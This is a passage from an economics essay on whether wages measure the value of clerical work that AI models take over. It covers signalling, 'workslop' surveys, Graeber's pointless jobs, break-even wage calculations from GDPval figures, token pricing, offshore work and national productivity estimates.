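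Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations. They compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Occupations that lost tasks requiring little expertise tended to gain pay and lose jobs, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain jobs. The rating is indirect, since a description can use plain words for difficult work, but it predicted pay levels. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that clerks became so productive that companies needed fewer of them.

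The change in pay doesn't measure a change in usefulness in either occupation. A warehouse needs accurate stock counts as much as it did in 1980, despite the 13 percent fall in pay. If language models take over drafting, and drafting was the part of the job that many applicants couldn't do, clerks' pay may fall even if the letters customers receive are as good as before or better. If models take over the simple queries and leave the disputed invoices, the remaining clerks may earn more. The economist Joshua Gans expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work than in medicine or management, but adds that much depends on which kind of task AI removes (Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*). Likewise, the unchanged pay of Danish chatbot users doesn't show whether they produced more.

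### Gains at other people's expense

All of these objections concern how much the work is worth, not whether it is useful to someone. Some work, however, benefits the employer mainly by taking something from others, so it is worth more to the employer than to society.

Ten suppliers are waiting for payment from a company that pays one invoice a day. Each day of delay costs a supplier $5, and a reminder takes $5 of a clerk's time. The last supplier in the queue sends a reminder and moves to first, which saves it nine days, or $45. The other nine each wait one day longer and lose $45 between them. The clerk's work was worth nine times its cost to the employer, but it left the ten suppliers together $5 worse off. If all ten send reminders, the order stays the same and they have spent $50.

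Real reminders also do some good, such as bringing a lost invoice to light. But much office communication competes for attention in this way, including sales emails and requests marked as urgent. If a model writes reminders for a few cents, each supplier can send one every day, and the clerk who receives them has ten more messages a day to open.

Part of a job application's value lies in the effort it requires. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* sets out the principle, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence in 1973, that a signal is credible if producing it takes more knowledge or effort from some people than from others. Suppose a tailored cover letter takes $10 of a strong applicant's time and $20 of a weak applicant's, because the weak one has to look up what the job involves. If the letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $15, only strong applicants write one, so an employer can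 use it to identify them. If a language model cuts the cost to $1 for everyone, it becomes worthwhile for both to write one. The employer can then no longer use the letter to tell them apart and has no reason to pay $15 more for it.

Something like this seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off jobs. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied the site because employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes and badly need a way to tell them apart, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Employers used to be willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications fitted the job, but they no longer were after language models arrived. The median application letter was 79 words before ChatGPT and grew longer afterwards, according to an Economist article reposted on The Living Library.

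*Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, reports that models improved cover letters, most of all for weaker applicants, but didn't bring them more interviews, because the improvements came in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using models, they valued good human-written letters more highly. This suggests that a signal can keep its value if readers can tell who made the effort, though this is becoming harder as models improve.

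Cover letters are the clearest exception to the fourth step. A model's cover letter can be better written than the applicant's own and still be worth less to the employer. Blind comparisons show that models match professionals at many writing tasks, but they can't detect this loss because graders aren't told who wrote each version. The exception probably matters less in ordinary clerical work. A supplier who asks why an invoice is unpaid wants to know about the two extra boxes, and the answer is equally useful whoever wrote it. An apology to an angry customer or a tailored bid for a contract is more like a cover letter.

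### Costs passed to the reader

A sender can also save time by giving work to the recipient. If a model saves the sender six minutes on a message that eight colleagues each take a minute longer to understand, the company loses two minutes:

net saving = sender's time saved − (number of readers × extra time for each).

The sender will still report saving six minutes. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Their examples include memos, reports and emails. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 41 percent remembered receiving a specific piece of workslop that had affected their work, as they report in Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026). More than half admitted sending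 some.

eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’* reports that recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident of workslop. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* gives the cost as $186 per employee a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These two figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 41 percent of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $76 a month. If it applied to all 10,000, the total would be $22.3 million a year.

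At the median American wage, $76 is about three hours of work, roughly a third of the time that British civil servants said Copilot saved them in a month. The two surveys covered different people in different countries, and both relied on what people remembered or guessed, so the comparison shows only that the time spent on repairs could be large enough to matter. The workslop survey also has no baseline for how long people spent deciphering each other's confusing memos before 2022. BetterUp, which helps companies manage their staff, has a commercial interest in the problem.

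A larger survey suggests that these problems also occur outside America. Among 32,352 workers in 47 countries, more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. More than half had presented AI-generated material as their own. This makes more work for readers, because if they don't know which documents came from a model, they must either check all of them or trust all of them.

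People might also send more emails if language models make them easier to write. The randomised Copilot trial found no increase, but few of the participants' close colleagues had a licence, and the researchers couldn't see whether messages became longer. So the trial can't show what happens to an inbox when everyone who writes to it has a model.

### Jobs that seem pointless to the people who do them

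The anthropologist David Graeber rejected the idea that pay shows work is worth doing. In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013), an essay for Strike! magazine, and in a later book, he argued that employers pay huge numbers of people for work that those people privately believe is unnecessary. He defined a bullshit job as one that the person doing it can't justify and is fairly sure the world would be no worse without (Clouette and Graeber, interview). His examples included receptionists and administrators.

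Graeber also explained how companies that seek profit could end up paying for such work. He argued that much of modern business makes its money by appropriating wealth instead of producing goods, and that powerful people in these businesses hire subordinates for prestige, who then get assistants of their own. The argument is somewhat plausible within a single department, since a manager who hires an assistant is usually spending someone else's money.

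Graeber put the share of pointless work at half or more. He started with a YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. He then added parts of other people's jobs, citing a report that American office workers spent 46 percent of their time on email, administrative tasks, interruptions and wasteful meetings. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, object that people who report spending time on email are not saying the email is pointless. That seems right, since Graeber's method would count a clerk's reply to a supplier as waste.

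The question was more direct in several later surveys. All the figures below are from 2015, and the wording of the question seems to make a large difference.

| Source | People asked | What they were asked about | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov poll used by Graeber | British workers | A meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo | 1,811 American workers | A positive impact on community and society, and useful work | 19% |
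| Dur and van Lent | Over 27,000 workers in 37 countries | Whether the job is useful to society | 8%, with another 17% unsure |
| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in the European Union | The feeling of doing useful work | 4.8% |

The second row comes from the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, which describes a study by the sociologist Simon Walo, and the third comes from Dur and van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* (2018). Country differences can't explain the whole range, because Dur and van Lent's British figure is 10 percent, far below YouGov's 37. Many people who think their work is useful to a customer would hesitate to call it a contribution to the world.

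The results for clerks are mixed. Soffia and colleagues found that 2.8 percent of general and keyboard clerks rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, compared with 7.2 percent of the group that includes bookkeeping and stock clerks. The figure was 9.7 percent for refuse workers, whose usefulness Graeber never doubted. Walo compared people with similar levels of routine, autonomy and management quality, and found American office assistants 1.6 times as likely as others to call their work socially useless. His study supports Graeber's claim that the occupation matters, but not the idea that close to half of jobs are useless.

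Workers' opinions are also weak evidence of what their work adds, in either direction. Dur and van Lent suggest that dividing work into small, specialised parts can make useful work look meaningless. A clerk who matches invoices with orders may never hear about the overcharges this prevents. Soffia and colleagues found that people whose boss respected them and who could use their own ideas were more likely to feel useful. They concluded that bad management can hide a worker's real contribution. Walo agrees that poor working conditions can make a useful job seem pointless.

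People can also overestimate how useful their work is. A clerk who gets their employer's invoice moved to the front of a customer's payment queue has good reason to feel useful, but other suppliers lose what the employer gains. Surveys of workers therefore can't measure the difference between private and social value. Dur and van Lent looked for an objective measure of usefulness and concluded that one is hard to find and may not exist.

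They did find a modest reason to doubt the second step in the short run. More people call their jobs useless when the economy is weak, which fits the idea that firms keep staff with little to do until business recovers. In a bad year, an employer may knowingly pay someone more than their work adds, because hiring and training a replacement later would cost more. The second step is therefore more reliable over several years than in any one month.

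### One employer's saving and total output

Pay does directly measure what an employer stops spending if it needs fewer hours. An employer that buys one less hour at $24.36 saves that amount, minus the cost of the model, whether the work was useful, competitive or pointless. The effect on total output depends on how the freed hour is used and on what happens to the people at the other end of the email. The table leaves out the cost of the model and assumes that the task, if someone still does it, is done as well as before.

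| What happens when the clerk's hour is no longer needed | Employer's saving | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk finds equally productive work elsewhere | $24.36 | At least $24.36 |
| The clerk finds no other work | $24.36 | None |
| The clerk finds other work, but the model's messages take other companies' staff an extra hour to read | $24.36 | About none |
| The employer drops the task because nobody needed it, and the clerk finds other work | $24.36 | At least $24.36 |

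The first and last rows include "at least" because the new employer may also pay less than the clerk's hour adds. In the second row, the economy produces the same amount with one hour less of work, so output per hour rises. A company can therefore truthfully report higher labour productivity after dismissing clerks while the country as a whole is no richer.

The employer's accounts look the same in all four rows. Wages are therefore good evidence of how much money an employer could save. They are also decent evidence that a task is useful to firms when many competing firms have paid for it over many years. Finding out whether total output rises would require tracking the clerk's work in the next job and the time that recipients spend reading.

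The last row also suggests a simple test for an employer who is about to automate a routine report. If the clerk stops sending it for a month and nobody asks for it, the company can drop the report and save the full cost of producing it without buying a model.

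## How wage levels enter the estimated saving

Most dollar figures for what AI is worth are the estimated hours a task takes a person multiplied by that person's wage. The result is what it would cost to have people do the work at current pay, so the same letter counts for more if a well-paid person usually writes it. The wage also affects how much an employer saves by using a model, and sometimes whether it saves anything.

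### Hours multiplied by a wage

To value each task in OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues averaged the experts' estimates of how long it takes and multiplied the result by the median American wage for the occupation. The 220 tasks are worth $398 each on average, though half are worth less than $175. By the same method, the clerk's ten minutes on the unpaid invoice are worth $4.06 at the median bookkeeping wage of $24.36 an hour. Ten minutes spent on the same email are worth $0.67 at $4 an hour, an assumed wage for a clerk in a low-wage outsourcing country.

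In November 2025 Anthropic applied the multiplication to 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Claude estimated from each transcript how long the task took with AI and how long a professional would need without it; neither time was measured. The researchers then matched the tasks to O\*NET occupations and official wages. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 without AI, and the implied time saving was about 80 percent. The average cost was $133 for management tasks and $8 for food preparation tasks.

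Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. A routine email is a short task, so its estimated value is probably too high. The estimates also leave out any work after the chat ends, such as checking a figure against the accounts. That may be one reason why Anthropic estimates an 87 percent time saving for writing invoices, memos and similar documents, while workers with a Copilot licence spent only 12 percent less time on email.

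For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues used prices instead of wages. The freelancers who supplied the projects reported what each one had cost, which was $632.60 on average and $200 at the median. The average project took 28.9 hours, so the freelancers earned about $22 an hour, compared with about $42 for the work in GDPval, partly because the kinds of work differ. A price is better evidence than a wage of what a client will pay for a finished job, although these prices are self-reported.

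Mazeika and colleagues use the prices to calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if the client always chooses the cheapest method that works. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do only the first, for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5 percent, although the agent completed a third of the projects. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking which of the agent's projects are acceptable, which is often the largest cost in office work.

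### The break-even wage

Patwardhan and colleagues do count the cost of checking. In one of their scenarios, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If everyone earns the same wage, the expected cost of a task is

cost = M + R × wage + (1 − a) × H × wage,

where M is the model's cost, R is the hours spent on review, H is the hours a person needs without the model, and a is the acceptance rate. Without the model the task costs H × wage. The difference is

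saving = (aH − R) × wage − M.

The part in brackets is the working time saved, and the model pays for itself when that time is worth more than M. The break-even wage, the hourly wage above which using the model costs less than paying a person to do the task, is therefore

break-even wage = M / (aH − R).

In the 2025 results for GPT-5, the professional's time per task (H) was 404 minutes, review time (R) was 109 minutes, and the share of work accepted (a) was 39 percent. The professional's work cost $361 on average, 474 times as much as GPT-5's, so the model's cost (M) was about $0.76. Accepted work saved an average of 158 minutes per task (0.39 × 404). Subtracting review time leaves 49 minutes, or 0.81 hours, so the break-even wage is about $0.94 an hour ($0.76 / 0.81).

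Almost any employer pays more than that, so by this calculation GPT-5 was worth using almost everywhere. For identical output, the saving is about $19.50 per task at $25 an hour and $2.50 at $4 an hour. As a share of the original cost, the savings are similar, at 12 and 9 percent. An estimate in dollars therefore depends mostly on whose wages the researchers used.

The formula also shows why a model's price is a poor guide to its value. If the acceptance rate is below R/H (27 percent here), review takes more time than the accepted work saves, so the model loses money at any wage. The table applies the formula to the four OpenAI models with published costs.

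| Model | Acceptance rate | Cost advantage over the professional, ignoring review | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | None |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | $2.00 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | $1.36 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | $0.94 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model and the only one whose use lost money. An office that tried it on every task would have lost almost an hour per task, even if the model had been free. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper before counting review and rework, and 1.18 times cheaper after.

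If every attempt has the same chance of success, trying the model again after a failure doesn't change the break-even wage. A person who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds pays (M + R × wage) / a on average, which is less than H × wage under the same condition as before. The saving does grow, from $19.50 to about $50 per task at $25 an hour. In practice the chances are not equal, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as Mercor's test of repeated attempts suggests. But Patwardhan and colleagues expect people to improve their instructions after a failure and to review faster with practice.

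The break-even wage of $0.94 is a rough figure, partly because it multiplies averages. GPT-5 did better on short tasks, where a success saves less time. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, and half take 700 minutes and have a rate of 28 percent. Multiplying the averages, 400 minutes and 39 percent, gives a saving of 156 minutes per task before review, but the true saving is 123 minutes. Subtracting 109 minutes of review leaves only 14 minutes, which raises the break-even wage to $3.26. The $0.94 could also be too high, because elsewhere the paper gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.5 hours, not 404 minutes. Using 9.5 hours would lower the break-even wage to about $0.40.

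The acceptance rate matters more than either correction. The 39 percent includes only work that graders judged at least as good as an experienced professional's, but about 82 percent of GPT-5's work was probably usable. An employer who accepted all the usable work would save about $92 per task at $25 an hour. Newer models reach similar rates by the stricter standard. If a model matched GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent and cost ten times as much as GPT-5, its break-even wage would still be only about $2 an hour.

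### When the reviewer earns more

Using a single wage for worker and reviewer is convenient but often wrong, since managers usually check clerks' work. If the reviewer earns *k* times as much as the worker, the acceptance rate has to exceed *k* × R/H, so paying the reviewer twice the worker's wage raises the threshold from 27 to 54 percent. GPT-5 would have fallen below that threshold in 2025, losing about $26 per task for a $25 worker and a $50 reviewer. A model with GPT-5.5's win rate would comfortably exceed it.

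The comparison understates the saving from using the model, because the formula includes no cost for reviewing the person's work. If the manager has to read every document anyway, including those that a person redoes, the break-even success rate for a reviewer on double pay falls to 35 percent. The 109-minute review time is probably also too long, because graders spent it comparing at least two unlabelled documents, which is more work than approving one. However, a manager who is responsible for the result might check some figures that a grader would skip.

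### A short email at 2026 prices

A reply to a supplier takes minutes, while GDPval tasks take most of a working day. Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, costs $1 and $5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*.

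Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens for each reply, including the supplier's message and the order details, and writes 500, including any hidden reasoning. The clerk takes 2.5 minutes to write a reply without the model and one minute to check a draft. If the clerk accepts 80 percent of drafts, using the model saves an average of one minute per email (0.8 × 2.5 − 1).

| Model | Cost per email | Break-even wage | Saving per email at $24.36 an hour | Saving per email at $4 an hour |
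|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.5 cents | $2.70 | 36.1 cents | 2.2 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8 cents | $1.08 | 38.8 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 cents | $0.27 | 40.2 cents | 6.2 cents |

The table gives all three models the same acceptance rate, although the most expensive would probably do best. At the American wage, Astra is worth its extra cost over Haiku if clerks accept at least four more of its drafts per hundred. At $4 an hour, they would have to accept 24 more, which is impossible because the acceptance rate would exceed 100 percent. It therefore makes sense for a low-wage office to use a cheaper model than a high-wage office would use for the same emails.

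If the clerk has to reopen the invoice and the order to check each draft, review takes four minutes, which is longer than writing the reply, so drafting help saves nothing at any wage. An agent that does the whole ten-minute job could still save money, provided the clerk accepts more than 40 percent of its work. On WorkBench, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of tasks at 36 cents each and Kimi K2.6 completed 88.0 percent at two cents each, though these results are optimistic for disputed invoices. If the clerk accepted their work at those rates, Claude Fable 5 would save $1.98 per email and Kimi K2.6 would save $1.93 at a wage of $24.36 an hour. At $4 an hour, Claude Fable 5 would save two cents and Kimi K2.6 would save 30 cents.

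A strong model can also cost more than the clerk's time if it uses too much computation on a simple question. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks, GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 per task at its lowest setting and $3.26 at its highest. Those tasks are much harder than a payment query, but if a company spent $3.26 on every supplier email and the model saved a clerk about six minutes each time, the break-even wage would be above $30 an hour.

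People seem to avoid, to some extent, spending more on a model than the time it saves is worth. Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations with Claude to occupations and found that conversations typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those typical of the worst-paid third. A little under half of the link between pay and tokens came from differences in what people asked for, since apps take more text than email drafts. Model costs therefore tend to be lower for clerical work, which lowers the wage at which using a model breaks even.

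### Costs outside the formula

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If one GPT-5 task in a thousand leads to a $5,000 mistake that the reviewer misses and a person wouldn't have made, the expected cost is $5 per task. This raises the break-even wage from $0.94 to about $7.10 an hour. At $25 an hour, the saving falls from $19.50 to $14.50 per task. At $4 an hour, a saving of $2.50 becomes a loss of about $2.50.

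Missed mistakes take away a larger share of the saving in a low-wage office, because a payment to the wrong bank account costs the same at any wage level, while the time saved is worth less. The missed-mistake rate of one in a thousand is a guess, and nobody has measured the real rate for routine email. That rate could easily matter more than the price of the model.

Set-up costs also take longer to recover where wages are low. In the Philippine recruitment experiment, the voice agent had a fixed cost of $10,000. If a company spent that much to connect GPT-5.6 Sol to the mailbox of one clerk who answers 48 emails a day, 250 days a year, the savings in the table above would repay it in about two years at the American wage and 17 years at $4 an hour. With a hundred such clerks, repayment would take about a week at the American wage and two months at $4 an hour. Small offices in low-wage countries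 have the least to gain from building their own system.

Some costs continue after set-up. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists software to coordinate the steps, controls on what the model may do, and systems that find the right company documents for it. Companies also spend staff time changing how they work. Anthropic interviewed 58 companies about their use of Claude and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Staff time, unlike a model, costs less where wages are lower.

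Many offices pay for a licence per person, not per token. At an assumed $30 a month, a licence costs as much as 74 minutes of an American clerk's time, or seven and a half hours for a clerk earning $4 an hour. Workers offered Copilot saved about six hours of email time a month. If the freed time were useful, the licence would repay its cost several times over in the American office, but would not quite repay it where clerks earn $4 an hour.

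### Work in outsourcing countries

Low wages abroad might protect outsourced clerks from automation, at least for a while. Gartner (2026), a firm that advises businesses on technology, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it solves, more than many offshore workers cost. This is because it expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidising their customers, and businesses to use AI on more complex cases that need more tokens.

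The hourly wage equivalent to Gartner's price of $3 per problem depends on how fast people work. In the study of the early assistant, the mostly Philippine support workers solved about two problems an hour before they received it. At that pace, $3 per problem equals $6 an hour, and an American earning the occupation's median of about $21.50 would cost nearly $11 per problem. An AI system at Gartner's price would then be cheaper than the American but more expensive than anyone who costs less than $6 an hour, including overheads. If people solved six simpler problems an hour, that threshold would be $18.

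Recent prices support only part of Gartner's forecast. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best models have become more expensive. But Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis's main index at about 40 percent of the cost per task, so a given level of ability has become cheaper. Artificial Analysis also lists models whose cost per GDPval task rounds to zero. Cheap models can already handle many routine enquiries, so a company that uses AI only for those could avoid much of the increase.

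The payroll studies and executive surveys covered richer countries, so they can't show whether AI displaces offshore workers first. The best direct comparison of costs is from the Philippine recruitment experiment, in which the voice agent was not necessarily cheaper than human interviewers.

Review is a bigger obstacle to savings if it moves to a richer country. Suppose an American company replaces an overseas clerk earning $4 an hour with a model and has an employee earning $25 an hour check everything. The reviewer earns 6.25 times as much as the clerk, so on GDPval's 2025 figures the acceptance rate would have to exceed 169 percent for the company to save money, and even a perfect model would lose money. To avoid this, the company would have to keep reviewers abroad, check only a sample, or find a much faster way to check.

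Other features of outsourced work favour automation. It usually comes with written procedures and digital records, which suit an agent, and a client can shrink a contract without dismissing its own staff. Anthropic found that the 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring. A similar pattern in outsourcing would appear in smaller contracts, not in the client's payroll records. Gartner, however, expects changes in regulation to increase the volume of customer service handled with human help by 30 percent by 2028, which would support demand for people. On costs alone, AI is most likely to displace offshore workers from simple enquiries that need no review, and least likely from work that somebody has to check line by line.

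### From one task to the whole economy

The usual way to turn savings on tasks into a national figure also relies on wages. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that gives a simple rule:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

The share of tasks that AI affects is weighted by what the economy spends on each task, so an hour of a lawyer's work counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. Acemoglu estimated that about 20 percent of American work was exposed to AI and that automating 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. He took the saving in labour costs to be 27 percent, the average of two early trials. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost was 14.4 percent.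 Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years.

His 23 percent figure is the most outdated. It came from research on computer vision, where a company often has to build a separate system for each use, which is too expensive for many uses. A language model can draft a letter without a custom system. GPT-5's break-even wage was near a dollar in 2025, so the model's price hardly limits its use in rich countries. The exposure ratings date from 2023, before agents could complete office requests in several programs.

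The other figures have held up better. The average saving of 27 percent is higher than the 17 percent Coupé and Wu later found across 45 studies, and higher than the 12 percent saved on email in the Copilot trial. Slow adoption, which Acemoglu didn't emphasise, may also keep the affected share low. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and that people used it about 10 percent of the times they did those tasks. That is 1.4 percent of all work, less than a third of Acemoglu's ten-year figure.

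The same rule gives a rough figure for office work alone. Office and administrative staff probably receive no more than a tenth of American wages. If models helped with half of their work and cut the labour cost of that half by 17 percent, and labour were 60 percent of total costs, productivity would rise once, by about 0.5 percent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.6). If clerks earned half as much for the same work and nothing else changed, the estimate would be about half as large. If employers paid clerks only two thirds of the value their last hour of work adds, the clerks' share of wages would be too small a weight, and the true gain would be about one and a half times the estimate.

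### Estimates since Acemoglu's

Korinek and colleagues published their paper through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They offer three scenarios for the United States without assigning probabilities. The table compares the scenarios with Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's.

| Estimate | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain on those tasks | Total factor productivity |
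|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% lower cost | +0.66% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | 4% | 35% more output | +0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | 12% | 57% more output | +3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | 30% | More than double the output | +13.4% by 2030 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Every task seen in Claude conversations | About 80% less time | +1.1% a year for ten years |

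The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's figure within a few years instead of ten. According to Korinek and colleagues, the OECD's estimates are about the same size, while 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies resemble the substantial scenario. In Korinek and colleagues' August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent's answers also implied a gain in output close to that of the substantial scenario, and 53 percent said AI could already write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional.

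Anthropic's figure assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years, which makes the estimate too high, and that the models never improve, which makes it too low. The time savings are probably the weakest part of the calculation. Cutting the time by 80 percent means producing five times as much per hour. Korinek and colleagues, who relied on trials and on firms that adopted AI early, used a gain about a quarter as large on a logarithmic scale.

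In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) adjusted its productivity estimates for the possibility that Claude fails at a task. Its estimate for annual growth in labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 based on chat conversations, and to 1.0 based on business use, where the tasks are harder. Compared with a simple count of the tasks Claude could help with, the adjustment raised the estimated effect on data entry keyers and lowered it for teachers and software developers.

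The revised estimate includes an acceptance rate but still leaves out review time. For GPT-5 on GDPval, omitting it would have raised the estimated saving from 49 minutes per task to 158. The overestimate would be smaller for work that people can check quickly.

Korinek and colleagues also assume that some displaced workers search for a long time before finding another job. In the past, 28 percent of unemployed sales and office workers who found a job moved out of desk work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among desk workers rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent by 2030, and their wages end up 0.3 percent lower than they would have been without AI.

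In the extreme scenario, those wages end up 11.5 percent below that path, or 42 percent below it if pay adjusts freely. The clerk's ten minutes on the unpaid invoice, worth $4.06 at today's wage, would then be worth $3.59 or $2.35 before allowing for ordinary wage growth. A benchmark that multiplies hours by wages would therefore assign the lowest value to office work in the scenario where AI does the most of it.
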